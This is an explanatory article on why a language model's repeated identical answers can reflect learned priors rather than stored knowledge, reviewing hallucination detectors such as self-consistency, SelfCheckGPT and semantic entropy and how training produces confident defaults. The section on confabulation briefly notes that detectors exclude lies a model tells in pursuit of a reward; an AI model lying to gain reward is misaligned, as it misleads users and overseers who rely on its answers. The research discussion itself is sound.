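# When a language model's repeated answers reflect learned priors rather than knowledge

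## What is the difference between repeating an answer and knowing it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and it retains much of the information in that writing in some form, so it often answers factual questions correctly. It also gives false answers, called hallucinations, in the same fluent style. Because a model's output is partly random, a popular way to catch hallucinations is to ask the same question, say, ten times in separate conversations and compare the answers. If the answers vary widely, the model is probably making them up. Many detection methods treat answers that all match as a sign that the model knows the fact.

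A model may repeat an answer without knowing it. With no information about a particular person, it can still name the same birthplace ten times because people with that surname mostly come from one country. The source of the randomness in its answers helps explain this.

### Samples and temperature

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) describes language models as essentially probability distributions over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The new token is added to the text and the process repeats. So for any question, the model defines a distribution of possible answers, and a sample is one draw from it.

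A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). At *T* = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and lower values make the most likely token even more likely. For an answer one token long, lowering *T* from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two candidates at 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.84 and 0.16, and the chance that ten samples all give the more likely answer rises from under 3% to over 18%, even though the model has learned nothing new.

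At temperature 0 the software picks the top token at every step, which produces the greedy answer. Repeated runs should then agree whatever the model knows, so agreement at this setting is not evidence of knowledge. In practice the runs can differ a little. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering post by Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 answers that the company drew at temperature 0 from the open model Qwen3-235B, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The answers included 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round numbers, the order of additions affects the rounding, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. Once the company fixed the order, all 1,000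 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar effects from changing the number or version of the graphics processors.

The Feynman answers also show why it matters what one counts. The most common full text appeared only 78 times in 1,000, yet every text put his birth in the same city. An agreement rate, meaning the share of samples that give the most common answer, is only informative about facts if it treats different wordings of one meaning as the same answer. (Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely samples spread over different meanings, rests on the same idea.)

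Users of some recent models can no longer choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they have switched reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells them to leave it out, and reasoning is always on in those models. Samples from such models use the provider's settings and include intermediate reasoning before the answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it, each weighted by its own probability, so ten matching answers may have come from ten different lines of reasoning.

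### What ten matching answers show

Suppose a model's favourite answer has probability 0.95. The chance that ten independent samples all give it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At probability 0.80 the chance falls to 11%, and at 0.99 it rises to 90%. Unanimity among ten samples is therefore evidence that the model's distribution is concentrated on one answer. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten matching samples out of ten rule out a probability below about 0.74 for that answer, and a hundred out of a hundred rule out a probability below about 0.97.

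Taking more samples gives a better estimate of how often the model gives its most common answer, but doesn't show why it gives that answer. The model may have stored the fact or worked the answer out from the prompt. It may also have a habit of giving that answer, as when a model asked for random lottery numbers keeps producing the same ticket. More samples would help distinguish these cases only if habitual answers were reliably less frequent than factual ones, which we can't assume in advance.

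### Priors, defaults and the test of changing the case

In statistics, a prior is an expectation held before seeing the particulars. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, illustrate the idea with lifespans. A model that estimates how long a man will live from a description of him may use both the description and background information about how long men usually live. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a lifespan *h* given data *d* is proportional to *p*(*d*|*h*) × *p*(*h*), where *p*(*h*) is the prior. If the data do not favour any lifespan over another, *p*(*d*|*h*) is the same for every *h*, and the estimate depends only on the prior.

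Zhu and Griffiths tried to measure the priors of GPT-4, then a leading model. They told it a man's current age, took its prediction of his lifespan, drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and fed the new age back in. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each. If each prediction is a draw from the posterior distribution given by Bayes' rule, the predictions eventually follow the prior, whatever the starting age. The results looked much like those psychologists had obtained from people, both for lifespans and for other quantities, such as the running times of films.

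In a similar experiment with coins, the method seemed to show that GPT-4 had a prior that nearly every coin lands almost always heads or almost always tails. Cui and Yu found that a model without any prior could produce the same results by scaling up the proportion of heads in its prompt, such as answering 70 heads in 100 after 7 in 10. This happens because a chain that reaches 0 or 10 heads can never leave. They tested six models from 2024 by varying the starting point. On coins, GPT-4o mini's results depended on where the chain began, as the scaling explanation predicts, even though the temperature was 1. On lifespans, every model ended up in about the same place wherever the chain began. The lifespan prior therefore looks real, but the method probably produced the extreme coin results. The coin case also shows that a near-certain answer can come straight from the prompt.

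Here, a learned prior is what training has led a model to expect of answers of a certain kind, before it uses any information specific to the case. A default answer is the one the model gives from its learned prior when it has no such information. Knowledge is information stored in the model about the particular case. Unlike a default answer, an answer based on knowledge changes when the case changes.

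*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored information about Lindgren, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. Tove Jansson, who wrote the Moomin books, also had a Swedish name but was born in Helsinki. A model that relies on names would answer "Sweden" for both women, while one that has information about each would answer "Finland" for Jansson.

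A fair test changes the correct answer but keeps surface cues the same, because a model's defaults follow those cues. If we replace Lindgren with Kye Ji-Su, another name from the same paper, a model that relies on names will still change its answer, to South Korea. A model can't have stored facts about an invented person, so Saynova and colleagues used made-up names to collect examples of answers that come purely from habit.

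Robert Nozick proposed a similar requirement for human knowledge in 1981. He argued that a person who knows something must be tracking it, meaning that they would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) calls the first condition sensitivity. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) applies both conditions to a soldier in a tank who believes someone is a civilian. If the soldier would have believed the same of a combatant, he does not know it, even if he is right. These conditions are hard to test directly on language models because nobody can rerun history with Lindgren born in Oslo and train a second model on the resulting books. Researchers have to compare her with someone else instead.

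A weaker definition would count confident defaults as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reviews five philosophical accounts of knowledge and translates them for language models. One account equates knowledge with true belief and excludes lucky guesses because it does not count a guess as a belief. But in the translated version, a model believes a statement if it has high confidence in it relative to the alternatives, so a default with probability 0.95 counts as a belief. The account also requires consistency with the model's other beliefs, which a default can satisfy. A model that gives Sweden as Lindgren's birthplace because of her name may well say, for the same reason, that she grew up speaking Swedish.

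### Right and wrong, known and guessed

Crossing the source of an answer with its truth gives four combinations.

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored information about the case** | Recalled fact | Learned falsehood |
| **Learned prior** | Lucky default | Wrong default |

A model can give the same answer every time in any of these cells. "Knowledge" is a slightly awkward word for the top row, since nobody can know a falsehood in the ordinary sense, but in both of that row's cells the model holds information, true or false, about this particular case.

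A default answer that happens to be correct causes the most trouble for measurement, because it looks exactly like recall. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws 32 samples for each fact and calls the fact "Highly Known" if at least 85% of them are correct. The fact about Lindgren would earn that grade even if the model said Sweden for every Swedish-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, had completed correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study factual recall. They judged that 510 of the completions probably rested on cues such as names, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. The two groups may overlap, and obscurity is only a rough guide to what a model has stored, but either group is large enough to spoil a study of recall.

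Lucky answers of this kind can be common, because a default that follows a strong regularity will be right most of the time. Most people with Swedish names, for example, were born in Sweden. A correct default resembles the standard philosophical case of a man who sees a dog, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. His conclusion is true because a real sheep is standing out of his sight, but that sheep played no part in how he reached it.

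Wrong defaults and learned falsehoods are also easy to confuse, since both are false and both can be perfectly stable. A learned falsehood comes from the training text. If many websites give the wrong birthplace for a certain chemist, a model may store the mistake and repeat it, but it will give other answers for other chemists. A wrong default can arise without any mistake in the text. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, using 20,000 invented people. They correlated attributes such as birth city with surnames and trained small models on error-free biographies of half of these people. When asked about people who were not in the training text, the models gave confident false answers that followed the surnames, and did so more as the researchers strengthened the correlation. Correcting the training text could not have prevented these answers, since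 it contained no errors.

Outside such an experiment, the two are hard to separate. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer whose meaning every further sample repeats; they drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5. The definition covers both kinds of falsehood. They suggest that common misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training may cause these errors, but they did not test either explanation.

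A model can also contain a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model answered four differently worded questions about it correctly more often than not, including two that reversed the roles of subject and object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. When recall fails, a model may well give a default answer. That answer belongs in the bottom row even if the model has encoded the fact, so the distinction between knowledge and default applies to the answer on a given occasion.

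### How much unanimity is worth

Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, meaning it can recall them when asked. If its samples are unanimous for 90% of those 600, then 540 unanimous answers come from knowledge. The other 400 questions also produce some unanimous answers, and how well unanimity indicates knowledge depends on how many.

If unknown facts give unanimity 5% of the time, they add only 20. Then 540 of 560 unanimous answers reflect knowledge, a probability of 0.96, and a detector that trusts agreement will do well. If they give unanimity 50% of the time, they add 200, and the probability drops to 540 in 740, or 0.73. In symbols, with *k* for the share of facts known, *a* for the rate of unanimity on known facts and *b* for the rate on unknown ones:

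P(known | unanimous) = *ka* / (*ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*)

Unanimity multiplies the odds that the model knows the answer by the ratio of *a* to *b*. If *a* is 90%, the odds increase by a factor of 18 when *b* is 5%, but only 1.8 when *b* is 50%. If *b* is also 90%, the probability stays at its starting value of 0.60.

The results also depend on the starting share of known facts. The recall rates that Calderon and colleagues measured suggest that 60% is a little low for the best models on Wikipedia facts. With 70% known, the two results become 0.98 and 0.81. On a harder set, with only 30% known, they are 0.89 and 0.44, so with the higher value of *b* a unanimous answer would more likely than not be a default.

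The share of unanimous answers that are correct can be higher than the share the model knows. If every recalled answer is true and 30% of the 200 unanimous defaults happen to be true, then 600 of the 740 unanimous answers are correct. That is 81%, compared with the 73% that the model knows. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a correct answer, but the 60 correct defaults are reliable only as long as the questions resemble the typical case.

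Because the samples alone are not enough to determine *b*, we have to measure it with questions that we know, on independent grounds, the model cannot know the answer to. We then count how often its answers are unanimous anyway.

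## How do detectors turn agreement into a hallucination score?

Researchers first used agreement between samples to improve answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on maths and common-sense problems. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes self-consistency as still the simplest and most widely used method of its kind. Hallucination detectors also sample several answers to the same question, but they treat disagreement between the answers as a sign that the model may be hallucinating.

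### Why voting works on reasoning problems

In one test problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy solution left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Every correct method gives 25, while a missed step, a misread number or an addition error can each produce a different answer. Wang and colleagues therefore expected correct reasoning to agree on the final answer more often than incorrect reasoning.

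If wrong answers scatter widely enough, the vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that reasons correctly only 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, at 7% each, the right answer will win almost every vote among 40 samples. But if one wrong answer takes up 40 of those 70 percentage points, the vote will tend to pick it even though the model is right just as often, and taking more samples makes that more certain.

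Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question can't scatter, because there is only one possible wrong answer. One of the common-sense problems asks whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. PaLM's greedy answer was yes, and two sampled solutions correctly said no. One stated that Albany, New York, is the most populous, while the other compared population figures for the two cities, which Wang and colleagues note were not exactly right. Matching answers can therefore rest on incorrect facts even when the answers are correct.

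On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples giving the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested treating low consistency as a sign of low confidence. However, the argument about many routes to one answer applies to problems that take several steps. A model usually recalls someone's birthplace directly, so there may be no separate routes to compare. Detectors for factual text must instead assume that a model's answers will vary when it lacks the fact. They also need a way to decide whether two answers agree, which is easy for numbers but harder for sentences.

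### SelfCheckGPT compares a text with its alternatives

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explicitly assumes that a model's samples should contain consistent facts if it has learned about a subject, and should diverge and contradict one another if it is inventing them. In the paper's example, a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" should give "footballer" a high probability because Messi appears often in training text. For "John Smith is a", it should spread its probability over many professions. This is plausible for an ambiguous name, but the method depends on models spreading their probability in the same way for unknown facts in general.

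They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about a person at temperature 0, then 20 more at temperature 1, and checked each sentence of the first passage against the other 20. They tried five ways of doing this:

- measuring each sentence's similarity to the closest sentence in each sample
- writing multiple-choice questions from the first passage and answering them from the samples
- looking for words that rarely appear in the samples
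- using a classifier trained to recognise contradictions
- asking a language model whether each sample supports the sentence

The last of these worked best. For each sample, a "yes" (the sample supports the sentence) counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The average is the sentence's hallucination score. If 17 of 20 samples support a sentence and three do not, the sentence scores 0.15.

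Human annotators judged 1,908 sentences from 238 passages and found errors in 73% of the sentences. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores 73 on this measure, matching the percentage of sentences with errors. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Finding entirely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented was harder. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 on that task, compared with 29.7 for random guessing.

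In another test, the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score on the easier task hardly changed, but on the harder one it rose from 53.2 to 65.3. Checking against the real text evidently revealed errors that checking against other samples missed. GPT-3 may have repeated some of these errors across its samples, but the researchers did not separate repeated errors from other misses.

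### Semantic entropy measures spread over meanings

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed a way to summarise a set of sampled answers in one number. They calculated entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, over groups of answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

The method has three steps. The first is to sample several answers, often ten. The second is to put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A smaller language model trained for this task makes the comparison, and it sees the question along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own does not entail anything about France. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, the smaller model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5%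 on another. The third step is to find the probability *p* of each group and calculate

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model's token probabilities are available, they can be used to weight the groups. Otherwise *p* is simply the share of samples in each group, which gives what researchers call discrete semantic entropy.

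Suppose we ask ten times where a certain chemist was born. Seven answers say Leeds in various wordings, two say York and one says Hull. The discrete semantic entropy is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

If all ten say Leeds, the only group has *p* = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero. Other splits give these values:

| Sizes of the groups | Agreement rate | Semantic entropy (nats) |
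|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

Entropy gives more information than the agreement rate when the samples disagree, because it also reflects how the minority answers are distributed. When all the samples agree, the two measures give the same information.

The calculation doesn't use the chemist's real birthplace, so the score for the 7/2/1 split would still be 0.80 if we learned that he was born in York. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT as functions of the model's output distribution alone.

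Kuhn and colleagues tested their method on four open models from the OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the largest model, the method scored 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

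On CoQA the averages were closer, at 1.77 meanings for questions marked wrong and 1.27 for those marked correct. So even in the original results, the samples all shared one meaning on at least 23% of the questions marked wrong, since every other question had at least two meanings. Some of these answers may have been correct, because the researchers judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer.

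### Sample count, temperature and grouping

The score also depends on choices the tester makes, the simplest of which is how many samples to draw. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% has a true semantic entropy of 0.33 nats, but ten samples will all match 35% of the time, giving a score of zero.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, using five open models and four sets of questions. They treated the semantic entropy of 100 samples as the true value. The discrete version from ten samples was too low on average, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.3 to 1.4 nats depending on the model and the questions. The larger errors came from biomedical questions, which can have as many as 15 accepted answers.

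Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. One standard formula estimates the share of the distribution that a sample covers as 1 − *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples and *f*₁ is the number of meanings that appear only once. For the 7/2/1 split this gives 90%, so a corrected entropy would be higher than 0.80. A refined version of this correction cut the squared error by roughly half or more in many of the cases McCabe and colleagues tested. *SENECA* (2026) and *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) propose other corrections, and the gains in *Mind the Unseen Mass* were largest at the smallest sample counts. But when all ten answers match, no meaning appears only once, so the formula puts coverage at 100% and the corrected entropy is still zero.

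Temperature has a more direct effect. Suppose the probabilities of Leeds, York and Hull are exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and each answer is one token long. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35. At temperature 0, the entropy is zero for every question. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. Other studies have used temperatures up to 1, so a threshold chosen in one study may not work in another. With recent models that don't let users set the temperature, the score depends on the provider's choice.

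The grouping rule can change the score even when the answers stay the same. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model correctly answered 1 October 1998, but some samples gave only the year. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Two full dates and one year would score 0.64 nats under this rule, but zero if all three were grouped together.

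For short answers about people's lives, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group the BSkyB answers together, but it can also put contradictory answers in the same group. The standard procedure compares each new answer only with the first member of each group. If that member is "1998", both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998" can join the group because each is compatible with "1998".

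In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) needed a rule that would work in five languages, so they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose similarity was above 0.75. *Reliability Scales Inversely* instead sorts 25 samples by whether they support a particular claim, contradict it or do neither. Under this rule, a claim that all 25 samples contradict would have an entropy of zero, just like a claim that they all support.

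Refusals need a separate rule because ten replies of "unknown" agree perfectly. When GPT-4 declined to answer in more than half of the samples, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum.

### Softer measures of spread

Semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this puts "apple" as far from "granny smith" as from "house". Its method builds a table of similarities between answers, scales it so the diagonal adds up to 1, and calculates the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which summarise how many distinct directions the answers spread in. For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two unrelated answers (*s* = 0) have an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as semantic entropy gives for an even split, while two with a similarity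 of 0.8 have only 0.33. If all the answers are the same, the entropy is still zero.

EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *INSIDE*, compares the model's internal representations of its answers instead of their text. It computes the covariance matrix of the representations of ten answers and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. Answers with similar representations get a low score. Chen and colleagues noted that existing consistency methods had not dealt with hallucinations that a model repeats confidently. They tried to reduce these by cutting off extreme values in the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. This makes overconfident answers less likely, so repeated answers to the same question might vary enough for the score to detect a hallucination.

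### Which errors the methods target

Farquhar and colleagues, who published the best-known version of semantic entropy in *Nature*, aimed to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. Confabulations are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

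They explicitly excluded consistent errors that a model learns from false training data, such as common misconceptions, as well as lies told in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. All of these may look like confabulation to a user, but they attribute them to different mechanisms and state that the method does not help when a model's answers are systematically bad. Wrong defaults based on a surname would probably count as failures of generalisation, since they can arise without errors in the training data.

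The main tests covered six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.687. The tests counted every wrong answer as an error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy was not meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe the results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations, but 0.790 is the relevant figure for a user who wants to avoid all errors.

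Later descriptions often leave out these limits. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of six detection methods, describes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". But in its tests on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy was on average slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cherif attributes this to wrong answers converging on common misconceptions while correct ones varied in how they were framed. If so, the grouping step may be partly responsible, because it should have put different framings of one correct answer in the same group.

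The reversal was not uniform. Cherif inverted the scores before reporting them, and undoing this gives the largest model an AUROC of about 0.69 in the usual direction on a sample from TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit misconceptions. That figure is very uncertain because the four models together gave only about 14 correct answers to those questions. *HalluScan* is weak evidence that the reversal is general in small models, but it shows that low semantic entropy does not reliably indicate factual grounding.

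A similar assumption appears in work on token entropy, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities are at each step of a single answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, associate low token entropy with good support in the training data and expect it to rise when a model hallucinates. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another comparison of detectors, is more careful about semantic entropy, saying only that higher values mean a higher risk of hallucination. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* goes further, calling an answer more trustworthy when the samples agree and recommending the method as a safety gate for clinical work. Such answers may well be more trustworthy on average, but a gate that lets through unanimous answers will also let through the consistent errors that Farquhar and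 colleagues excluded.

The *Nature* paper may have caused part of the confusion. It defines confabulations as arbitrary, but its discussion describes the errors it detects as those caused by a lack of knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge and treats arbitrary or inconsistent answers as the result. But a model that lacks sufficient knowledge can also give the same default answer every time.

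## Why would a model that lacks a fact give the same answer every time?

A model's samples agree when most of its probability falls on one answer. If the model lacks the fact, we have to explain where that default answer comes from and why it is probable enough to appear in ten samples in a row.

### One guess for every unfamiliar question

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to continue a very large body of text and picks up most of its information. In post-training, it learns to answer questions and follow instructions, usually starting with fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples. Some of these examples contain questions about facts the model did not pick up in pretraining. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) investigates what a model learns from these examples.

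Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the examples. On a familiar question, the model can reduce the loss by using what it already has stored. On an unfamiliar one it has nothing that links the question to the answer, but it can still learn what the answers to such questions tend to be. The best it can do is to give the same distribution of responses to all of them:

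P_unf = arg min_P Σ L(P, *s*ᵢ)

Here the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *s*ᵢ is the target answer for example *i*, and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this distribution an intelligent "blind guess" and predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to it on any unfamiliar question.

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target answer. Under this loss, a model that doesn't know the answer does best by giving each option a probability equal to how often it is correct. Suppose half the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C. Guessing 50% B and 50% C gives an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while spreading the guess evenly over A, B, C and D gives ln 4, or 1.39. Complete certainty in B gives an infinite loss whenever the answer is C.

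They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, using multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. They made two training sets. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. After training, both models favoured the correct letter on familiar questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

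A similar experiment with trivia questions shows how developers can choose the default answer. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, gave that reply more often instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not tied to unfamiliar questions, and its replies did not depend on familiarity.

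The blind guess explains where some default answers come from, but it does not by itself explain why they repeat. Ten samples from an even spread over four letters will all match about once in 262,000 attempts, and ten from the B-and-C model about once in 512, so checking for agreement would show that both are guessing. A blind guess can look like knowledge only if the answers to unfamiliar questions are already concentrated on one response, or if something else concentrates the guess.

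### Rewards can favour a single answer

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a numerical reward for each one. Kang and colleagues also tried this on the multiple-choice questions, with an extra option for abstaining. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four letters earned on average

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

In one version, abstaining also earned −3, so guessing was the better policy, and the trained model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. In the other, abstaining earned 0, which made it better than guessing, and the model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions.

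By the same arithmetic, a model gains nothing by varying its guesses under rewards of this kind. If all four letters are correct equally often, always answering B also earns −1.75. If B is correct 30% of the time and the other letters 23⅓% each, always answering B earns −1.50, while guessing in those proportions earns only −1.73. Logarithmic loss moves guesses towards the proportions in the data, but reward favours the most common answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising the average reward of final outputs naturally narrows them, and that this is why models can converge on a few responses even when many are valid.

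A penalty for wrong answers does not remove every default either. With these rewards, an answer that is correct with probability *p* earns 5*p* − 3 on average, which is better than the 0 for abstaining whenever *p* is above 0.6. If a birthplace guessed from a surname is right 80% of the time, guessing earns +1 on average, so this reward would still train the model to answer "Sweden" for Swedish names, even if the developer meant it to discourage guessing.

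### Guesses that follow a cue

The formula above gives one guess for all unfamiliar questions, but a real model can tell a question about a birthplace from one about a date, and a Swedish surname from a Korean one. It can lower its loss by making a separate guess for each kind of question. These guesses are often concentrated on fewer answers, since the birthplaces of people with Swedish names vary much less than birthplaces in general.

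Wang and colleagues measured this effect using 20,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and an employer's city. With probability ρ, an attribute took the value assigned to the person's surname. Otherwise, the researchers chose it at random, with every possible value equally likely. Each person appeared about equally often in the training text, in 50 differently worded versions, so the researchers could vary ρ, the strength of the surname cue, while keeping familiarity fixed.

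If there were 100 possible cities and ρ were 0.9, the city assigned to a surname would be correct about 90% of the time. A model that used only the surname would have an average loss of about 0.8 nats per birthplace, compared with 4.6 if surnames carried no information. Memorising each person's birthplace could then reduce the loss by only about 0.8 nats, so a strong cue may both supply a confident default and weaken the pressure to store the facts.

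To test detectors, the researchers asked models about the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text, then changed the people's middle names to create people the models had never seen. The first names and surnames stayed the same, so a model that relied on the surname would be likely to give the same answer for both. The detectors used the probabilities of the answer's tokens, patterns in the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words), or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but all became less accurate as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most could no longer reliably separate known people from invented ones. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented biographies to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

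Training the models to refuse did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people with "I don't know" as the correct reply, then tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Models with about a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, refusal training worked because the model could distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. A strong surname cue probably makes the two harder to separate, because the model has a confident answer to both.

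The cue does not have to concern the person. In a further experiment, the researchers tied one attribute, such as profession, to a particular way of wording the question. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's text is under the model, was an almost perfect detector when the wording carried no information about the attribute, but it failed badly as the link grew stronger.

### Why a model that generalises relies on such cues

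Wang and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that these confident guesses follow from learning well. In their simplified setting, questions are points on a sphere, and each point has an answer of +1 or −1. The answer is +1 with probability 0.99 in one region and −1 with probability 0.99 in another. These "correlation regions" correspond to informative surnames. In the remaining, noisy region, each answer is a coin flip, so a model can learn a particular point's answer only by memorising it.

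The learner outputs a number *f*(*x*) for each point *x*. Its sign is the prediction and its size is the confidence, and a detector flags the prediction as a hallucination if the size falls below some threshold. In the +1 region the average answer is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The expected squared error of an output *f* there is

(*f* − 0.98)² + 0.04

The learner does not know the answer for an unseen point in this region. An output of 0, the equivalent of "I don't know", has an error of 1, while an output of 0.98 has an error of 0.04. To predict unseen points well, the learner must therefore be confident about them.

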